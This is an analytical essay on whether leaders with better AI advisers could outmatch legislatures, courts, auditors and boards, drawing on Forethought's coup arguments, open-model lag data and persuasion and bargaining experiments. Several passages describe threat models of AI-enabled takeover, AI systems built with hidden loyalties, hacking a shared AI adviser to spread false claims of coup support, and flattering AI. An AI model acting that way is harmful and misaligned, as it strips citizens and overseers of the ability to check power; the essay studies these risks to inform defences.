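# Unequal access to AI strategic advice between leaders and the bodies that oversee them

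## Strategic advice from AI, and the bodies that check leaders

Presidents, ministers and company heads answer to other bodies. Legislatures question them, courts can overturn their decisions, auditors examine their accounts, boards can dismiss them, and opposition parties try to replace them. Leaders and these bodies can now both use AI to plan, predict and argue, though often they use different systems on different terms. The question is whether a leader with a much better AI adviser could outmatch their overseers, and whether the overseers could get one as good.

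In a hypothetical case, a transport minister has ten days to prepare for a committee hearing on a rail contract. Her office has the newest model from a leading AI company, running inside the ministry's network with access to every email and draft about the contract. Her staff use it to rehearse the hearing three hundred times, simulating each committee member from past speeches, and she arrives with a short, accurate answer to nearly every question that came up in rehearsal. The opposition members on the committee have two researchers and a general-purpose chatbot, which parliament's rules bar from confidential papers. The ministry sends them nine hundred pages the evening before the hearing. The chatbot summarises the public pages competently, but the bundle omits a memo in which an official doubted the cost estimate, and nobody on the committee knows to ask for it. The committee learns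 very little, even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

### What strategic advice covers

Strategic advice is advice on how to reach a goal when other actors have their own goals and will react. It includes working out which clause of a statute a rival will rely on and how to pre-empt them, but not summarising the statute, which is ordinary office work. The term covers planning, forecasting, legal analysis, negotiation and persuasion.

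*Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes three tools that developers could start building with current models. The forecasting tool takes a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, and turns it into several questions precise enough to answer. It then looks up how often comparable things have happened and returns probabilities. The scenario tool starts from a situation and a proposed move, identifies the main actors and simulates the choices of each, using a "game master" model to judge what each round of choices leads to. After hundreds of runs, it reports the likely outcomes and the moments that decided them. The third tool uses company filings, past behaviour and known interests to suggest what somebody is trying to achieve with a public statement or action.

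Forethought rates current AI forecasting as comparable to that of strong human forecasters, but is less confident about AI-written scenarios. Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known and use the score to improve the system, whereas nobody can check a scenario set in 2030 until then. A minister's office could simulate a hearing three hundred times and learn mostly about the assumptions built into the model running the simulation. A leader's advantage may therefore be smaller than it looks, and experimenters have only begun to measure how much a better AI adviser helps.

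Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group could seize power if it had exclusive access to the kinds of AI help a leader might want, including political strategy and finding legal loopholes.

### The overseers

An overseer is a body with a duty or a right to check a leader. Six kinds matter most:

- A legislature can summon officials, demand documents, block laws and refuse money, and to do this well it has to know which document to ask for, what a programme costs and what a bill would do once in force.
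- A court can set aside a decision that breaks the law, so its judges need to test the government's reading of the statute and whether the evidence on file supports the reasons given.
- An auditor can inspect records and publish what it finds, usually without power to order a change, and it needs to compare official claims with far more files than its staff could read.
- A company board hires and removes the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, which calls for a view of the company's prospects and risks that does not come only from the chief executive's own staff.
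- An outside evaluator, such as an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, holds whatever access a contract or a law gives it, together with the weight of its published findings, and has to establish what a model can do and what its developer may have hidden in it.
- An opposition party can ask questions, propose amendments, publicise failures and offer itself as the alternative, and for that it needs its own costings, its own legal criticism and some idea of what the government will do next.

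These powers differ greatly in force, and better analysis does not make up for a missing power. In the United States, almost every House committee lets its chair issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). Most Senate committees require the chair to get the consent of the senior minority-party member first. Minority members cannot open an official investigation or issue a subpoena alone. They have a limited right to call witnesses, and in the House each committee member gets up to five minutes to question a witness. Otherwise, they can only ask for voluntary cooperation. An AI system might identify exactly which memo a minority member should request, but the agency could still refuse to provide it.

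The same guide lists what seems to make oversight effective. AI might plausibly supply several of these things or make them easier to obtain: investigative skill, the ability to identify the information needed, and preparation for hearings. It could not plausibly do the same for others, such as a chair with a long-term commitment to oversight, cooperation between the parties, and follow-through afterwards.

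### Why leaders know more to begin with

Leaders had an advantage over their overseers long before AI, most visibly in staff. A ministry employs thousands of people who work on its subject all year, while a committee has a handful who also cover other subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) cites Woodrow Wilson's 1885 view that vigilant oversight of administration is as important as lawmaking, and suggests that the size of the modern executive may have made that oversight more demanding since then.

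Leaders also control the records. The executive branch writes the files and knows what exists, while outsiders have to guess. In *Trump v. Mazars*, the US Supreme Court described a Congress without information as "shooting in the dark". A president may claim executive privilege, a right to keep deliberations confidential that Congress can overcome by showing sufficient need. An agency may say that another law forbids disclosure. Settling such a dispute takes negotiation or a lawsuit, and the policy can go ahead in the meantime.

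One person at the head of a hierarchy can also change course overnight, while a committee has to agree on what it wants to know, find a date to meet and often wait for another body to act. But many political systems have veto points, stages at which one body can stop a decision whatever the others have agreed. An opponent needs to win at only one of these to block a leader.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a study of how American law controls government agencies, traces the history of this problem. New technologies create problems that only experts can handle, so governments hire experts, and then courts, legislators and voters cannot follow what the experts are doing. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". In his first case, American railway track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, and neither judges nor state legislatures had the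 expertise to say what a reasonable freight rate was. Congress created an expert commission to deal with the railways in 1887, but judges could not assess the commission's economics either. Almost a century later, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," as the Supreme Court deliberated over a technical dispute about air pollution.

According to Caputo, the law let judges check agencies without becoming as expert as they were. It settled who had authority over what, required agencies to decide on a written record and give reasons, and forced them to disclose the information that a reviewer would need. A court could then confirm that an agency had evidence and had explained itself, even where the court could not tell whether the decision was right. This required a great deal of procedure. For example, the US government recently took three years to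 change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air, and in doing so processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble.

Overseers have never matched the expertise of the people they check, yet oversight has worked, if imperfectly. An overseer with weaker AI may still be effective, since checking a decision can be easier than making one. But having to produce records and reasons restrains an agency partly because the work is laborious, and an agency with good AI could write a thousand polished pages in support of almost anything. Caputo is more hopeful, arguing that AI could let courts and legislators question large records cheaply, which human experts never could. Both effects may well occur, in which case the balance depends on who has the tools. US agencies already use AI, and their 2025 inventory recorded 3,611 uses, 445 of which they classed as high-impact.

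### How AI capacity can be unequal

Two bodies that both have AI can still differ widely in their capacity to use it for strategy, which depends on at least seven factors.

The most obvious inequality is in the models themselves. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have the strongest ones first and may not sell access to their most dangerous abilities. The timing of access also matters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that companies already use models internally for months before release. Governments can get early access too. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites a US executive order that gives at least some parts of the government privileged access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month's delay is minor over a decade but matters a lot if an oversight hearing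 falls within it.

Safety restrictions could make two versions of the same model give very different strategic advice. AI company employees can use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, while the public gets a more restricted version. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), point out that an AI adviser might explain how to advance a politician's narrow self-interest, or might refuse and help only with socially beneficial ends. If a leader's version will plan a campaign against a troublesome auditor and the auditor's version refuses to discuss it, the two have unequal access to advice even though they use the same model.

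Computing budgets also matter. Running a model to produce answers, known as inference, uses computing power, and strategic tools tend to use a lot of it because they run many simulations or search many documents. Forethought worries that if results keep improving with spending, those who can afford the strongest foresight will use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Data can matter just as much, because a model can reason only from what its user shows it or what it can find. Forethought concedes that analysis is often most valuable where the relevant information is most hidden, which for a ministry means its own files.

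Leaders have sometimes faced tighter restrictions on using AI tools than the public has. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models because of government requirements for such tools. The early access in the American executive order suggests that this obstacle has since shrunk for some officials in Washington. Overseers face similar obstacles whenever they handle confidential papers.

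Last, somebody has to ask the AI a sensible question, notice a wrong answer, and turn a right one into an amendment, a lawsuit or a vote. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, finds that Congress lacks such people when the subject is AI itself. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that congressional aides come to him because their boss wants to do something about AI and has given them no other direction. Briefings sponsored by AI companies fill the gap, and the companies also offer pay that Congress cannot match. The shortage can be reduced, since the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has increased its technology team from 49 staff to more than 100 since 2019.

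Leaders can also waste good advice. Officials often choose human advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, and may follow only the AI advice they find appealing. An AI system that flatters its user would make this worse, and could leave a leader with the best model in the country less well informed than a sceptical committee clerk using last year's model.

Equality in one of these respects does not bring equality in the others, as the rail hearing shows. If parliament buys the committee the minister's model, the committee still lacks the memo. If the ministry then hands over every file on the contract, parliament's rules still bar the researchers from loading the confidential ones into the model. If those rules change, the researchers can afford perhaps ten simulated hearings against the minister's three hundred. If they get the money for the rest, two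 people have to read three hundred transcripts in whatever remains of the ten days. Each remedy helps but leaves the next obstacle in place, and a different institution controls each one.

Even if leaders and their overseers had equal access to AI, the companies that build and control the systems could gain power. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), distinguish two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. It might favour whoever can most readily use the most capable systems or, where both sides of a contest can get them, the companies behind them. Their experiments raise the second possibility but did not test it. It bears on any plan to equip a legislature with a commercial model, and especially on overseers whose job is to check the company that makes it.

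Parity means that an overseer has AI capacity comparable to that of the leader it checks. It could apply to the model, the computing budget, the data, the permission or the staff, and the term means little unless it is clear which. A legislature could quickly get the same model as the president's office by buying a subscription, if the supplier sells it. Parity of data would require opening the president's files, which was a subject of constitutional dispute long before AI.

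### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the documented arrangements are American, and most date from 2025 and 2026. They involve the president and the federal agencies, the two chambers of Congress and their research and budget offices, and the heads of the large American AI companies with their boards and outside evaluators. The examples from Britain and Albania involve governing parties that use AI and the oppositions that face them. Most cases are American partly because of where the models come from. According to Forethought, as of April 2025 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, and all three are American or American-owned.

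American findings do not transfer easily to parliamentary systems such as Britain's. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that in parliamentary systems the executive's civil servants play a larger part in developing policy, whereas the American system leaves Congress to write the laws. A British government also normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so much of the checking falls to opposition parties that cannot outvote it. Senate aides' access to good AI tools is therefore a poor guide to how such a party would fare.

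## Forethought's argument about exclusive access to AI advisers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote in April 2025, makes the fullest case that a leader could use better AI to escape oversight. They describe three ways AI could help a small group take over a state. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, developers could build AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people could gain exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. The argument about advisers rests on exclusive access.

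In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and moves one power after another into the executive. The gradual removal of checks by those in office is known as backsliding, and it ends in an executive coup if nobody stops it. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020, although it is hard to name the day it changed. A leader who proceeds in this way has to judge repeatedly which step to take next and who will resist it, and an adviser supplies that kind of judgement.

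Forethought's argument concerns AI much better than any on sale in 2025, surpassing top human experts at strategic planning, persuasion and similar skills. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each working around the clock and perhaps doing a month's thinking in a day. A leader with exclusive access would have something closer to a private civil service of brilliant strategists than to a chatbot.

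### How access narrows

Forethought expects that fewer organisations will build frontier models and that fewer people inside those organisations will be able to use the best ones.

Rising costs should reduce the number of companies building the most advanced AI. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Serving one more customer costs little by comparison, and industries with high fixed costs and low running costs tend towards monopoly. Progress could also speed up once AI systems can do AI research, in which case the first company to reach that point might pull far ahead before its rivals get there. A company with a large lead can also protect it by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for rules that hamper them.

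Governments might go further and merge frontier AI development into one national project, either to keep the models away from rival states or to pool computing power. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A month later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that a superintelligent system strong enough to give a state a decisive advantage over other countries would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. A race would make this worse, because the state would have to build the system quickly and in secret, without consulting the public.

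Forethought doubts that a monopolist would sell its best model to everyone, though doing so would make the monopoly matter less. Developers will probably keep the most dangerous abilities, such as weapons design and hacking, off the market for good reasons, and they already delay the release of ordinary abilities by months. A sole project would also have no competitor to lose customers to.

Access inside AI companies is still fairly broad because researchers need the strongest models to do their work. Forethought expects this to change as the models become more dangerous and companies restrict even their own staff. Leaders may be exempt from these restrictions. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use by arguing that it saves time or reduces legal liability, and a president could demand it for national security. Senior people also decide who gets computing power. If AI then replaces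 the researchers, they lose their access, and the company has fewer people who might notice and report misuse. Forethought adds that, as of April 2025, companies had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do. A board that doesn't know which models its chief executive is using cannot ask for the same access.

A year later, there was little sign of access narrowing to fewer companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single index of model capability. By late April 2026, the best released models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 155 and 160, with overlapping margins of error. Because the scores cover only released models, they cannot show whether access has narrowed inside the companies, and outsiders have few other ways to find out.

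### From advice to power

Forethought argues that a leader with exclusive access to an adviser this good could win elections by large margins, choose better deals and alliances, exploit legal loopholes, and dismantle checks on their power with a plausible excuse for every step.

For example, a president might want to be rid of a troublesome audit office. The AI reads every statute that mentions the office and finds that it cannot publish a report without its head's signature, that the president nominates the head, and that no law sets a deadline for doing so. When the current head retires, the AI drafts a respectable reason for a slow search and works out which legislators are likely to complain and what the president could offer each of them instead. The post stays empty for two years, during which the office cannot publish reports. A good human lawyer could have found the same gap, but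 a large AI workforce could find every gap of this kind in the law, rank them, and time each move for a week when the press is busy.

In Forethought's more extreme scenario, a head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development into a new agency, and keeps the strongest systems for himself. His party wins landslides with targeted messages. He watches the population and takes selected opponents to court. He then uses AI to carry out a cyberattack, lets a foreign power take the blame, and declares an emergency. By the end, he has enough influence over public opinion to dissolve the legislature and replace it without serious opposition.

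Several of these steps require more than advice. Surveillance requires data and legal authority, prosecutions require prosecutors and judges, and the cyberattack requires a hacking system. The election victories depend on how far AI can shift votes, which persuasion experiments have only partly measured. The scenario also opens with its most visible step, since nobody can quietly merge the country's AI companies into a government agency. In most democracies the legislature would have to fund the merger, and it could refuse even if it had no AI. But legislators would have to see the danger at that point, and a head of state who invokes a foreign threat usually finds plenty of support.

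Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how large an advantage AI will have over humans in politics and strategy, though its argument depends on that advantage. It argues for acting anyway because the danger is likely enough, and sharing such abilities easy enough, that waiting for proof would be a mistake.

### The rule on sharing

Forethought argues that developers should typically share strategy capabilities widely, ideally with the public. Where public release would enable misuse or cause disruption, they should still share them with several independent groups, including the AI project's employees and board members, auditors, representatives of all political parties, and foreign governments. A longer list of possible recipients adds regulators, outside evaluators, international organisations, journalists, civil society groups and academics. Neither list includes judges, though both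 are open-ended.

The recipients should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. If a developer withholds a powerful capability from them, they should at least be able to monitor others' use of it through saved logs and transcripts.

Forethought treats other abilities differently, and the difference comes from weighing two risks. Coup risk is the danger that one group uses a capability to overpower everyone else. Proliferation risk is the danger that the capability reaches terrorists or hostile states. Both depend on who has access:

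- If one actor has access, the coup risk is very high, and Forethought strongly advises against this arrangement.
- If nobody has access, both risks are low for as long as the safeguards hold, but a single person who gets around them becomes the one actor with access.
- If several trusted bodies have access and watch each other's use, none of them has a monopoly, and the capability stays out of dangerous hands.
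- If everyone has access, nobody has a monopoly, but the proliferation risk depends entirely on what the capability is.

Military capabilities should therefore stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them, and hacking capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems. A tool that plans election campaigns or searches statutes for loopholes is much less dangerous when anyone can use it. Forethought thinks sharing such tools widely is unlikely to be catastrophic, and expects most of them to do good.

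The sharing rule mainly addresses equal access to the model. Forethought warns that this may not be enough, because a few people could still hold an advantage if they had most of the computing power needed to get the best results from a model that everyone could use. The rule also doesn't give others access to the leader's files, so an opposition party with the president's model would still have to rely on public documents.

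Forethought pairs shared access with limits on what the AI will do. Government systems should serve the official purpose of the institution that runs them and refuse to advance its leaders' private or party interests. In a company, AI should not help executives weaken board or shareholder oversight. These limits are hard to apply to democratic backsliding, since much of it looks like ordinary politics. A leader might ask for a list of the vacancies a president may fill, or for a draft statement about a slow appointment, and either request is innocent on its own. Forethought accepts that some misuse might be visible only across many sessions, so it wants independent people to review the logs.

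The leaders the rule would constrain are also well placed to block or repeal it. Forethought replies that a government cannot alter a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that other powerful people who benefit from shared access will resist losing it. It also suggests that many would-be autocrats are opportunists, who might never plan a seizure of power but would take an easy chance. Rules that a determined leader could remove might still stop an opportunist. This seems right, but the argument is weakest for the leader who worries Forethought most, one who has already centralised AI development and writes the terms of service himself.

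### Who has to obey

Somebody has to act on an AI adviser's advice, and Forethought's own account starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. When Filan asked whether exclusive access would be enough for an executive coup if the leader had no loyal AI systems in the army and the government, Davidson answered that this was "a lot less clear". He thought the leader would mainly use the adviser to work out how to get such systems installed. Alternatively, extremely capable AI could design weapons that a small group could make in automated factories, but Davidson conceded that this depends on the more "sci-fi" claims about superintelligence.

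Davidson also thought that a leader could stage a coup without a brilliant AI adviser. If a president insists that military robots must obey the commander-in-chief and wins that argument, he already has the force he needs. On Davidson's account, then, exclusive access to advice is not necessary for a coup and may not be sufficient.

The objection is weaker against backsliding. Officials refuse illegal orders far more readily than lawful ones, and exploiting a loophole is lawful. In the audit office example, a post only has to remain empty, so nobody has to break a rule or betray an oath. A leader's need for obedience therefore protects a country best at the end of the process, when the leader tries to dissolve the legislature, and least at the beginning, when the leader is collecting small advantages. A population that relied on the army's refusal to join a coup could lose most of its other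 checks before the army was asked to join one.

Obedience also depends on what people expect others to do. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other and so tend to join whichever side they think will win. Plotters capture the radio station because a broadcast can convince each unit that the others have already agreed. In Forethought's scenario for a military coup, most officers consult the same AI adviser because it is the best available, and the conspirators hack it so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support. This danger comes from everybody having the same adviser. An overseer who got equal access by buying the leader's own system would share this weakness, which is a reason to want several suppliers.

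Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one, because so many people were unhappy with its rule and the country could not function without them. He thinks AI that could do their work would weaken this check on leaders. But that claim is about replacing workers, and a leader who had only a superb AI adviser would still need them.

Filan also asked why other people would not use AI to stop the leader. Under exclusive access, their AI would be worse. But Davidson also pointed out that where AI systems carry out a government function, opponents cannot simply substitute their own, which could analyse and recommend but would have no legal authority to act. Legal authority also protects overseers, because a president's AI cannot vote in the legislature or sign a judgment, and a committee with mediocre AI keeps its power to refuse.

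### How long a lead lasts

Exclusive access also has to last long enough to be useful. The size of a lead depends on how many months it covers and how fast the models are improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete on their own, measured by the time a human would need for the same work, is doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. As a rough calculation, if task length doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months multiplies it by 2^(*L*/*d*).

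| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.49 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.36 | 128 |
| 12 months | 3.28 | 8 | 4,096 |

By Anthropic's account, its models went from handling tasks of about an hour and a half in March 2025 to tasks of twelve hours in March 2026. At that pace, a president who gets a model one month before the legislature can give it tasks about a fifth longer than the legislature's model can handle. If the president's model can handle twelve hours of work, the legislature's can handle about ten. A four-month lead reduces that to six hours, and a year's lead to an hour and a half. The pace was faster the year before, when task length grew more than twentyfold, from about four minutes to an hour and a half.

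The 30-day head start in the American executive order is therefore small on this measure. It would be larger if AI took over AI research and progress became four times as fast. In that case, shown in the last column, the same month would amount to a factor of two and a four-month lead to a factor of sixteen. Forethought's concern about short delays and its claim that a leading project could become uncatchable both depend heavily on this acceleration. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that rival states can keep up if capabilities improve gradually, and that only a very fast jump gives the first state a decisive advantage.

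These figures describe software tasks, and there is no accepted way to convert them into a measure of how good a model's political advice is. A model that can write code unsupervised for twice as long may be no better at guessing what a committee chair will accept. Davidson expects strategic planning to improve later than coding and mathematics, because a computer can check a program or a proof immediately. A political plan plays out slowly among many people, and it is hard to say afterwards why it worked. A lead in coding is not evidence of a lead in strategy, though developers might build special training for strategy.

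A lead also ends when the overseer can get something equivalent without asking permission. Open-weight models can help, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. No supplier can withhold a copy that an overseer already has, and a parliament can run one on its own machines and use it with confidential papers if its rules allow. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In the table, a four-month lead corresponds to a factor of two.

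Several findings suggest that the true gap is larger, at least for some purposes. In May, Epoch measured the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later found similar gaps on narrower skills. Open models were about seven months behind in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind at hacking in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven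 months, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models. But Interconnects notes that such tests use a simple standard set-up and leave out the agentic tools that models are trained to work with.

The lag between a closed model's release and the first open model to match it also leaves out the time the closed model spent in private use. If a company keeps a new model to itself for three months and open models then take four more to catch up, an overseer who relies on open models is seven months behind the company's executives, a factor of 3.4. Most overseers would be less far behind, since they can usually buy a closed model as soon as it goes on sale. The open-model lag applies if the supplier refuses to sell to them, which is a reasonable worry for a body that investigates the supplier.

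A lead could still do harm, because an election or an emergency vote may fall within it and some decisions are hard to reverse. But to exploit the lead, a leader would have to be ready to use the new model as soon as it arrived and recognize that it was time to act.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the power to choose who gets access

In spring 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, and decided it was too dangerous to release publicly. The company limited access to its own staff, a few customers, and partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The partners were to use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers gained comparable tools. Forethought had made a similar recommendation a year earlier, that hacking capabilities should go first to those who secure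 critical systems.

The episode led to a revised coup argument in which the danger is nearer and less dramatic. A small group with a model like Mythos would not need overwhelming force, because it could disrupt a few important systems at the right moment in a political crisis, with fewer accomplices and less expertise than before. The revised argument also shifts attention from the power of those who use the strongest model to the power of those who decide who may use it. Anthropic chose which organisations were important enough to protect and trustworthy enough to have access, and no agreed public criteria bound its choice. Anyone planning to seize power would therefore have a reason to pressure or infiltrate the company, and states that depend on its decisions might come to see access as a matter of sovereignty.

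Mythos is good evidence that access to the strongest models can narrow quickly for a legitimate reason. It is weak evidence about advisers, because finding flaws in software is a different skill from advising a leader on how to outmanoeuvre a legislature, and no single leader had exclusive access. Several organisations had the model at once, which is the arrangement Forethought prefers for dangerous capabilities. The case also shows a gap in Forethought's sharing rule. Forethought lists who should have access, but someone still has to choose the specific recipients and refuse others, and in this case a private company did both.

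Davidson noted the same imbalance between companies and governments. An AI company has exclusive access to its newest model by default, but a president could get it only by intervening substantially in how the company works. If exclusive access is dangerous, the danger will come first from company executives, who are much less known to voters than a president is.

### Overseers who cannot follow the reasoning

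Even without a coup, a large enough gap might make oversight meaningless, because the overseers could no longer tell whether a leader's reasons were good. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines an extreme version of this problem, in which a hypothetical superintelligent AI itself holds limited public authority, such as the power to verify a treaty, under human institutions that can suspend it. He argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental ability, which he calls cognitive comparability, and that several familiar checks fail without it.

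Central banks show how the checks normally work. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can compare inflation with the target, question the bank's head with the help of their own economists, and change the leadership through appointments. Each check can make up for weakness in another, so legislators may still be able to question the head of a secretive bank, or replace one who evades their questions.

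Rost argues that these checks fail together once the gap is large enough, because they all depend on the overseer's ability to evaluate decisions for itself. Published reasons and testimony are useless if nobody can follow or judge them, and dismissal requires somebody to recognise poor performance. He finds structural failures on four of the six standards he applies. Two of these, keeping the AI's mandate from spreading and avoiding reliance on a single system, look fixable through better institutions. He thinks the other two, whether people can accept reasons they cannot understand and whether they can contest a far more capable authority, need new political theory.

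Rost judges a superhuman authority by standards that assume human authorities, so one might object that he built the result into the method. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, which a rigged test would not, and that the exercise is meant to expose the hidden assumption.

Rost's argument does not carry over directly to a human leader with a better AI adviser. The leader still has an ordinary mind, and voters or legislators can remove a leader without understanding the advice behind a policy. The leader must also either understand the advice well enough to choose it or follow it on trust. If the leader follows it on trust, the adviser is close to governing, and Rost's case becomes more relevant. Rost uses *State v. Loomis* to show how the line between advising and governing can hold. In that 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult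 a proprietary program that scores the risk of reoffending, but required warnings about its limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. Rost thinks the line holds while judges can still form their own opinion, and doubts that it would survive a much larger gap in ability.

Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it. The risk program's reasoning in *Loomis* was hidden because its developer claimed a trade secret, and a leader's private AI advice is usually hidden too. A legislature that obtained the transcripts could read them and ask its own AI where the argument was weak. Subpoenas, disclosure rules and equal access can in principle solve this kind of secrecy, even if the leader's model is a few months ahead. Disclosure would fail to solve the overseer's problem only if the leader's adviser were so far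 ahead that neither the legislators nor the best AI they could obtain could check its work.

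## Experiments on what a better AI adviser is worth

Forethought's scenario assumes an AI adviser good enough to win landslides and find every loophole, and nobody has one to test. Researchers have studied narrower questions: how far AI can shift opinions in a text chat, how much a stronger model gains when it negotiates with a weaker one, whether AI advice improves decisions, how well AI predicts events, and how extra computing power affects performance. None of these experiments tests a government against its overseers. Most compare people who have AI with people who do not, a cruder inequality than the one between a minister with this month's model and a committee with last year's.

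### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people recruited online. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and nobody told the participants which. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

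Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points. The best tenth of the 1,154 workers who entered a separate persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2. The researchers also hired 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research each, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. None of the 275 workers and debaters individually beat the AI average.

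The fourth experiment used real money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The AI's advantage came mostly from the volume of text it produced. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers invited the debaters back, gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written, and repeated the contest. Coaching did not make the debaters measurably more persuasive, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its lead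 disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

A governing party could use this kind of advantage in a text-message campaign before an election, against an opposition that relies on volunteers. The advantage should shrink in a committee room, where a minister has to speak at human speed and questioning time is short. Her AI could choose better facts, but she could not deliver 37 of them in the time she has for 12. It could still fill her written evidence with claims faster than the committee's staff could check them. An auditor depends mainly on being right,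 and so has particular reason to worry that audiences barely noticed false claims.

In the experiments, though, each participant heard only one persuader, so no opponent rebutted false claims, and no strong model argued against a weaker one in front of the same audience. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long chat with a stranger, whereas most voters ignore campaign messages.

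The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, the researchers asked participants to rate the proposals again. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A leader would therefore gain most from persuasion in the last weeks before a vote, unless repeated conversations sustain the effect, which nobody has yet tested.

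### Bargaining

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a contest between unequal advisers. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then advertised the goods, haggled with one another and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees. The employees later met to exchange the goods.

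Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted for the real exchange, and participants learned which one after answering a survey about all four.

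People whose agent was Opus closed about two more deals each than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, sellers using Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so the stronger model was worth roughly an eighth of the price to either side. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference, so on this evidence an overseer with a weaker model could not close the gap that way.

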